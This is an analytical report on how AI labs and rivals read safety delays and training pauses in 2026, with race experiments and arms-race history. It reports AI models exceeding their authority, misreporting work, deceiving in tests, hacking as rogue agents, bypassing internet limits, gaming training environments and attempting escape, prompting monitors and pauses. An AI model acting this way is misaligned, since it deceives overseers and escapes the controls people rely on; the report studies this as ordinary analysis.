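| October | Anthropic says GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws |

Meta released Muse Spark too soon after the announcement for the release to be a response, and the model wasn't a close competitor anyway. Alexandr Wang, who leads the team that developed it, acknowledged that it trailed rivals in coding, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*.

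If GPT-6 Astra was instead the first rival model to match Mythos, releasing Mythos on 24 February would have given Anthropic a lead of 191 days. Its lead from the release of Fable 5 was 86 days, so the hold took up 105 days, or 55% of the possible lead. But counting from 24 February overstates the hold's effect, because Anthropic had only an early version then and would have needed time to test it anyway. Counting from the April announcement, the hold took up 63 of 149 days, or 42%. Both percentages fit Amodei's description.

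But the assumption about Astra may be wrong. In April, OpenAI was preparing Spud, a very large new base model, and a model built on it could have closed the gap well before September. The writer Ramez Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, to argue that Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and that Mythos put it only narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful, while Mowshowitz guessed in *Claude Mythos #3* that it was.

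A much larger estimate comes from *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, which extrapolates that Mythos could, about half the time, complete tasks that take a person 87 hours. The figure for Opus 4.6, which is two months older, was about 12 hours. But Opus 4.6 is also an Anthropic model, so the jump doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over other labs.

If Naam is right, Anthropic's lead in general ability may have been only weeks long, and holding back the model could have erased it, though its lead in hacking skills might still have lasted months. This makes Amodei's claim that the company gave up much of its lead more plausible than his claim about how long the lead was. The loss was also mainly commercial, because Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout.

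Amodei said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. If he is right, they treat a safety measure as a chance to win customers even when they share the underlying concern, but the only evidence is his word, and he is a competitor.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported its work. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain also said the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle.

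The Indian Express relayed a less flattering account from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the model had shown more deception in internal tests than OpenAI's earlier models. Outsiders couldn't check either account because they had no model to test and no system card.

OpenAI's announcement came a day before its conference for software developers and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, timing that could suggest a publicity exercise. But Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* notes that the *Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. A company seeking good publicity would also be unlikely to choose a story about its new model misleading users just before it addressed developers.

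OpenAI gave up less than Anthropic had with Mythos, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and lost only the withheld model's improvement over it, so the decision is a weaker costly signal. OpenAI also kept launching other products, unveiling a set of AI agents called Dots the day after the decision.

CBS News followed the announcement with comments from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about "doomsday narratives", and from the investor David Sacks, who thought warnings were "becoming a panic". Neither man runs a rival lab, and both were talking about AI warnings in general, though readers could easily have taken their comments as reactions to the decision.

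Rivals continued to release models. About two weeks after OpenAI's decision, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its own benchmarks showed ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Neither date shows that a lab sped up in response. Meta could hardly have produced a frontier model in two weeks, although it could have brought forward the launch of one that was already finished.

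### What did Meta delay?

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed that his company had postponed Muse by several months for more safety tests and security reviews. He was arguing that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October. The Muse delay helped his case because it suggested that a lab could act responsibly without an agreement.

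Six months earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that Meta had delayed a model for a very different reason. Meta had moved Avocado, its next model, from mid-March to May at the earliest because it trailed the leading systems in reasoning, programming and writing. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, and that Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini temporarily. The delay was awkward because a product manager had called Avocado Meta's most capable base model yet in an internal memo, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* (2026).

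Zuckerberg and the *Times* were probably describing different delays. ETV Bharat calls Muse a model, but Forlini identifies it as the personal assistant that Meta released in September, not one of the models that will power its later versions. Avocado may have become Muse Spark, the model Meta released on 8 April, though that was earlier than the reported May date. Meta then repeatedly postponed developers' access to Muse Spark and still had no firm date on 3 June, according to TechNews' *Meta 三度延期 Muse Spark 發表時程，開發者耐心快磨光了* (2026).

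The reports about Avocado therefore neither refute nor confirm Zuckerberg's explanation. Weak performance could have delayed the assistant too, because an assistant depends on its underlying model, and the *Financial Times* reported that Meta employees still preferred Claude to Muse Spark for software work. Zuckerberg also disclosed the delay only afterward, so rivals couldn't respond while it was happening, and they can't check the original launch date.

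Meta also cited safety as a reason not to release Muse Spark with open weights. Wang told Bloomberg that the model had triggered high-risk areas early in training, particularly in biology. Meta published a 158-page safety report that outsiders could examine, but a company with a new proprietary model also has commercial reasons to keep its weights private.

Meta's record will have made some readers sceptical from the start. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the company had "fudged a little bit" the benchmark results of Llama 4, its previous model family. A rival that remembered this would want more evidence than Zuckerberg's word. OpenAI's visible response was to the finished product, and Forlini presents Dots as OpenAI's answer to the success of Muse.

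### Delays with no safety explanation

Three unnamed people told the *New York Times* that Avocado was weak, while Meta said only that updates were coming "very soon". Meta previewed a large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in April 2025 and still hadn't released it a year later.

In December 2023, The Information reported, based on a leak, that Google had postponed launch events for Gemini because the model handled some non-English questions unreliably. Google announced Gemini the following week but held back Ultra, the largest version, until February 2024, saying it needed to complete trust and safety checks. Both reasons may have been true, but Google had more reason to publicise the safety checks.

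Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 late but did not say it was being cautious. Musk had promised the model by the end of 2024. In January 2025 he said that its pretraining had only just finished, and it came out in February. A rival could attribute the delay to an optimistic schedule without judging whether Musk had found a danger.

These cases suggest that the record is biased. Labs announce safety delays themselves, while performance delays usually come to light through leaks or broken promises, and some never do. A rival that counted only announced reasons would overestimate how often safety is the real cause, and would have few confirmed performance delays to compare with a new announcement.

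### Which readings did later evidence confirm?

Releasing a model can test a claim about what it can do, but it reveals much less about why the developer waited. GPT-2's release showed that the danger was small, but not whether OpenAI had been sincere. The release of gpt-oss confirmed Jin's report about the model's size, but not the rumour that Kimi K2 had frightened OpenAI into waiting.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was dangerous more than Altman's suggestion that Anthropic was selling fear. In August, OpenAI gave a similar reason, dangerous hacking skills, for delaying GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's statement that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws also supports the claim, though Anthropic is not an independent source. Neither shows whether Anthropic also welcomed the publicity, since an accurate warning can still help its business.

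Even a public release may not let outsiders fairly test a decision to hold back a model. Fable 5's safeguards block the functions that worried Anthropic, so if outsiders fail to make it attack software, that might show only that the safeguards work. They would need access with the safeguards off, as Anthropic's cyber-defence partners partly have with Mythos 5. If OpenAI repairs GPT-6.1 Astra and releases it under another name, outsiders can measure how the repaired version behaves, but they would need the withheld version to check the original decision.

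## How have rivals read pauses in training?

When a developer pauses training, its rivals have no model to test, so they depend mostly on what the developer tells them and when.

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed two pauses in the second half of 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules; some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Astra work that met the rules; smaller runs | 7 and 18 August |
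| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk training environments; some hacking tests | Sales of existing models | 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Product launches | By 25 September |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Sales and releases of other models | 26 October and 30 November |

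### August: OpenAI slows down

OpenAI had begun to slow down before it formally announced that it was doing so. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. On 7 August it suspended any work on Astra that did not meet its new requirements, which included isolated test environments and monitoring wherever the model acted as an agent. OpenAI had given no release date for Astra, so competitors couldn't work out how long the hold had delayed it.

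The second announcement, on 18 August, covered reinforcement learning and the largest planned run. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

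Altman's admission fits a real hazard better than a publicity exercise. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking can also serve as advertising, but few customers want a model that pursues its own goals. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, gave this reading some outside support when he said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought.

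OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had both left recently, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. He still thought the effort was legitimate. A rival could learn something even from a pause meant to stop resignations, since the people threatening to leave may have seen the test results.

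Of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic came closest to publicly judging its pause. In a 186-page report on 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. According to Axios's summary, Anthropic argued that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. That would imply that OpenAI had stopped because its own protections were weak, and that other labs could carry on. But Anthropic published the report about a week after OpenAI's first announcement and four days before its second, so it had probably written much of the report before either. The idea of a standoff in which OpenAI "blinked" comes from Axios.

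It is harder to tell how Google, Meta and xAI read the August pause, because neither of these Axios reports on it quotes anyone from the three companies. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, along with some from OpenAI and Anthropic, did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with more than 1,100 signatures. The letter asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatures show that some staff at rival labs took the danger seriously, but they are little evidence of what those labs' leaders thought of OpenAI's decision.

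OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first hold. A competitor that had counted on a gap of several months would have been wrong.

### Anthropic turns out to have paused too

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training as well. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models, lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic later described a narrower pause to investors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and suspended certain hacking tests before release.

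If the pause lasted at least three weeks and fell between the end of July and 31 August, it must have been under way on 14 August, when Anthropic explained in the August report why its models didn't require one. The two positions are compatible, because a lab can suspend its riskiest training environments and still think a general pause unnecessary. But a competitor who read only the report would probably have thought Anthropic was training at full speed.

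The disclosure also strengthened the case that OpenAI had found a real hazard. Both companies traced part of the trouble to their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to get a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. They also built similar defences. OpenAI's new system alerts staff within 30 minutes and stops the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time, while Anthropic's blocks suspected escape attempts and calls in a person. Both labs had an interest in presenting the problem as one that engineers could fix. Still, a rival that had blamed OpenAI's pause on carelessness now had to explain why a second lab with a reputation for caution had run into much the same problem.

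Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, treated both pauses as a possible success for the open letter. He asked that the labs act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything. He evidently took Anthropic's pause as genuine, but he was speaking only for himself. Nolan thought the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

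### September: OpenAI stops again

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, 23 days after it had restarted its largest run. This pause went further than the August one. The company said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October.

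A second stop so soon after the first suggests that the August repairs were incomplete. It could also mean that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, and halted work over an event it would have tolerated in July. A rival that accepts the first explanation should expect its own repairs to be harder than they look. One that accepts the second should expect OpenAI to pause again and perhaps to progress more slowly.

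None of OpenAI's main rivals visibly slowed down in response to its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause and probably before it knew of one. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported, and Meta followed with Muse Wonder in October. Each company must have had its model nearly ready beforehand, so the dates show only that none of them held back a release because of the pause.

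The order of releases left OpenAI at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged in the autumn that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next versions arrived. He said Argon and Wonder were still in their evaluation periods and thought they were almost certainly not as good as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic then decided to delay a training run of its own. It may have felt able to wait because its strongest competitor had just lost time. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by roughly the same amount that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to about 25 days, compared with 42 or more for Anthropic, but the labs stopped different kinds of work, so the days are hard to compare. If the comparison is even roughly right, Anthropic lost less time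 relative to OpenAI than the six weeks suggest. Amodei gave no sign that OpenAI's problems had influenced him.

### November: a pause with no incident behind it

Amodei presented Anthropic's postponement as a choice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him as writing that the company had decided the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are so close to one another and are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead over China. It is also about a third of the four months by which freely downloadable models trail closed ones, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

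The postponement covers only pretraining of the next model. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei's announcement did not promise to stop smaller experiments or reinforcement learning on existing models, and that customers kept all the models they already had. Amodei rejects a full halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

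Six weeks is also a minimum. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, had made a similar recommendation in August, arguing that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. But competitors can't plan around a delay whose end depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

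### Did the start date really move?

The harshest criticism came from Tech Trenches, which asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original date in November and will not see the run begin.

Amodei's figures imply that, if the delay from November to January was exactly six weeks, the run was originally due on or after 20 November. If it was due earlier, the delay was longer, possibly two months or more. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they are evidence only that its account is consistent.

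A commenter called Archimedes suggested an innocent reason the delay might mean little. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of their training anyway, so the gap before the next run would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but it is less convincing against Archimedes' version, in which employees might sincerely regard the gap as both convenient and good for safety.

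Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is better evidence, and it predates the essay. This prospectus, which a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public, is dated 26 October, 35 days before Amodei's announcement. In the section on risks, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Tech Trenches cites this as proof that the November announcement was old news, which Anthropic had first presented to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership on safety.

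The filing also makes the delay more believable. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. A company looking for publicity would be unlikely to announce the news first in some 94 pages of risk factors. If its lawyers insisted on the disclosure, they must have thought the delay large enough to matter to investors.

In the prospectus, Anthropic explained the delay as a way to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the essay, Amodei also gave better alignment as a reason. The difference matters to a rival. A delay for security is compatible with purely commercial motives, since any company would want to protect an asset that took months and many millions of dollars to make.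 A delay for alignment would be stronger evidence that Anthropic was worried about how the model might behave. The alignment work may have been part of the plan all along, or Anthropic may have added it once the extra weeks were available.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares first sold for $83, eleven days before the announcement. They rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a loss.

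At least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. The blogger himself points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock. He says he cannot tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

His two complaints also conflict. If investors had known about the delay since October, they had already had five weeks to take it into account, including eleven days with the shares trading. In that case, the rise on 30 November can't have been a reaction to the delay. Investors might have been responding to other parts of the essay, such as Amodei's proposals for legislation, or to something unrelated.

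Even a share-price move caused only by the delay would be poor evidence about the race. Share prices reflect expected earnings, so investors might welcome a delay that made a disastrous theft less likely even if they agreed that it let competitors catch up. Investors also differ in how they view warnings. In August, Axios cited a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's backers wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, although another backer told Axios that the warnings were credible.

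### What Anthropic says it lost

Anthropic's defenders point to its other sacrifices. Amodei claims that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. On LessWrong, RogerDearnaley argued that the November announcement was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work and improving its security.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to the prospectus, Yeni Şafak reported. The company therefore has good reason to fear a late model. But a six-week delay would cost it less than six weeks of that revenue, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model unless a competitor offered something better. The loss depends on what OpenAI, Google and others release early in 2027.

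Anthropic also warned investors that rivals with fewer safety restrictions might improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in this section of a prospectus, so the warning does not show that a loss has occurred. Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, presumably to reassure shareholders, and concluded that the company would not pace development on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. A rival would be right to wonder whether the filing or the announcement was more accurate.

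### The 14-day rule

One of those steps limits how Anthropic uses its own new models. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, Lotz reported. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first step towards preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human direction. He would like Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

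The rule affects Anthropic's use of AI in its own work, which the company values. In its autumn review, METR estimated that around 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress probably came from the company's own use of AI. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this.

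During the 14-day wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. For example, the rule would set them back a little over one day if the new model let them work 10% faster, and seven days if it doubled their speed. The rule therefore slows Anthropic only slightly today, but would slow it much more if AI research became as automated as Amodei fears. He may intend this, but it also means that a competitor learns little about Anthropic's resolve from its decision to adopt the rule now.

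Competitors cannot observe whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei mentions nobody who would check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety work from product work, because a tool that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its alignment and also makes it a better product. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, and he writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

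### Was OpenAI's loss any more real?

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". They added that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. That comment was about rivals in general, and Altman did not mention Anthropic's delay in his accompanying post on X.

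OpenAI's claim deserves the same questions as Anthropic's. The first objection, that only the company knew the original schedule, is just as strong here, since OpenAI had not published a timetable for the work it interrupted. But outsiders knew what had set off the September pause, which makes OpenAI's claim easier to believe, because an embarrassing incident is harder to invent than a planned start date.

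OpenAI is weaker on documentation. It plans to wait until 2027 to sell shares, so it has no share price to argue about and has made no equivalent disclosure to public investors under threat of legal penalties.

The objection that Anthropic kept launching products also applies to OpenAI, which unveiled its Dots agents during the September pause. The objection is weak in both cases, because a pause in training affects products that would have appeared months later, and a company can still sell what it has already finished.

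OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, but it stopped a wider range of work. A lab loses more per day when its staff can't test their best models or let them use tools than when it postpones a single run and gives its researchers something else to do. It is reasonable to think that OpenAI lost real progress.

The size of that loss is less certain. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had fallen behind Opus 5.5 that autumn, but OpenAI had also dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. That alone could explain why its best public model looked weaker. Talk of slowing down may also have done some damage. Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some buyers. That would have hurt both labs and perhaps helped Google and Meta.

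### Pauses after an incident and pauses chosen in advance

The first three pauses came after incidents or alarming test results, but according to Amodei, Anthropic chose the fourth without either. A rival can learn different things from each kind of pause.

Rivals can learn more about danger from a pause that follows a public incident, because they know what happened, can look for the same fault in their own systems and can see whether the developer's repairs hold. They learn less about the developer's motives, because a careless company might also pause once its staff, its customers and the government were all watching. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious lab has a 90% chance of pausing after a public incident and a careless one has a 70% chance. A rival that was 50% confident that the lab was cautious before the pause would be only 56% confident after it.

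A pause chosen in advance should reveal more about a lab's motives, since nobody forced the lab to stop. If a cautious lab would announce one with probability 0.3 and an indifferent lab with probability 0.1, the same rival would become 75% confident that the lab is cautious. This assumes that the indifferent lab has to give something up. If it can present a delay that would have happened anyway as a precaution, it might make the announcement with probability 0.25, and the rival's confidence would be only 55%, slightly lower than after the incident.

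Anthropic's November delay falls somewhere between those last two cases. The prospectus makes it likely that the company postponed the run, and the staff transfers make a cosmetic delay less plausible. Neither rules out that the run would have started late for other reasons. Competitors may get a little more evidence in January. A lab indifferent to safety would be reluctant to extend the delay and lose more ground, but a lab still waiting for chips or data would extend it too.

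## What do experiments and past races show about how competitors react?

Release dates rarely show whether a lab reacted to a competitor's delay, because outsiders don't know what the lab would have done without that delay. In an experiment, researchers can at least watch every move and know what each side stands to win or lose.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

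Unsafe development also paid more straight away. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time under a 60% maximum ran a 30% risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds.

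These rules determine what each player could expect from sticking to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player facing a Safe one | Safe player facing an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two policies does better by matching the opponent, as in an assurance game. But players could switch between rounds, and any lead won the whole prize. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in a nine-round race would win all 100 units with only a 10% risk of a setback, even under the 90% maximum. This may help explain why people chose Unsafe so often when the risk was high.

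Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group later, after the early players behaved differently from their original model. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

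The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning the researchers did not commit in advance to testing them. Such findings are more likely to be flukes, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was imitation. When a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the race was roughly level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83% (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

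The effect of a player's position in the race was less clear. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), and each step behind with 34% higher odds. The paper's title is partly based on this result, but the result is fragile. It lost statistical significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The same regression also implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

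Both results are weaker in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. The opponent's effect shrinks by more than half, to 0.282 (p = 0.057), while the effect of position stays about the same size (p = 0.064). Neither meets the usual 5% threshold. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between aggressive pairs and cautious ones.

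The researchers also simulated a population of players who copied whichever strategies earned most. The simulation fitted the human data best when the tendency to copy was very weak, which means random variation caused much of the simulated behavior.

### What the players knew that labs don't

The game leaves out the main difficulty in reading a safety delay, which is telling whether the rival is really being cautious. Each player saw exactly what the opponent had done, and the opponent could not lie about it or present a technical problem as caution. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people act when they know whether a rival has been careful. If the imitation effect is real, a lab convinced of a rival's restraint should be somewhat more willing to hold back too. The experiment did not test how much evidence a lab would need to be convinced.

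The experiment also can't show how much competition contributed to the Unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a comparison group that developed the technology alone. According to their summary of older experiments on contests, people tend to take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the results depend on the details of the contest.

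The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt everyone, including the labs that had been careful. A participant playing for a bonus of at most £5 is a poor substitute for a company that answers to investors, staff and regulators. An individual can change course in two minutes, but a lab responding to a competitor has to move people and computing power it has already committed.

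### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game and compared their choices with the human participants' choices. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

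The models also differed in what their choices depended on. The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor on each group's moves and measured how heavily it relied on each input. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictor's total reliance for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose moves were easier to predict from the gap between the players. A model can also play Unsafe about as often as people do and still react very differently. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average for Unsafe play, but the opponent's last move accounted for only 7% of its predictor's total.

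Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as willing to take risks rather than cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues also reran the regression on the human data and got almost exactly the original coefficients. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't replicate the experiment, because no new people played.

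For companies, the study is useful mainly as a warning about simulations, because anyone could make a language model play a reckless or a careful lab by changing a sentence in its instructions. How Claude plays the game isn't evidence of how Anthropic's managers would respond to a delay at OpenAI, and Pham and colleagues say the game does not model the full structure of frontier labs.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

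Past arms races provide evidence that the experiments lack, because governments had to judge rivals they couldn't observe. Writers on AI races often cite two cases in which one side badly overestimated the other.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. As a sign of German interest, the letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany did have a uranium project, but in 1942 its army concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. German physicists carried on with a much smaller effort to build a reactor. The Allies didn't know about that decision, so they still treated the lack of news from Germany as a reason to hurry.

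In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build one, continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning that Germany had given up, but almost nobody else did. By then the project had other purposes and its own momentum. A lab that learns its main rival has really stopped may carry on for similar reasons, such as other competitors, promises to investors or data centres it has already paid for.

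Rivals are sometimes right to suspect that silence hides secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin to say so. But an outsider can't tell from secrecy alone whether a project is going well, because wartime governments also keep weak projects secret.

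The comparison with AI labs fails in several ways. Germany and the Allies were at war and had no trusted way of reassuring each other, while labs sell products, hire one another's staff and publish test results. An article in Lawfare objects to the idea of an AI race because a race implies a finish line, and because AI knowledge spreads so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors too. If so, being a few months behind is less dangerous for a lab than the Allies believed it was for them. The objection is weaker if AI systems come to do most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow.

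In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence projected that he could have hundreds within a few years. Spy planes failed to find them, but they had photographed only part of the country, so people who believed in the gap could suppose the missiles were elsewhere.

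In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its first long-range missile, which was cumbersome, and was waiting for a better one. The United States had been ahead all along, but it had already sped up its own missile programmes that spring.

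Khrushchev's boasts made the lack of visible missiles look like concealment. If a lab has often exaggerated its progress, its rivals could likewise mistake a genuine delay for a cover story. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, also tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. A lab's research team that wants more computing power has a similar reason to argue that a quiet competitor is racing ahead.

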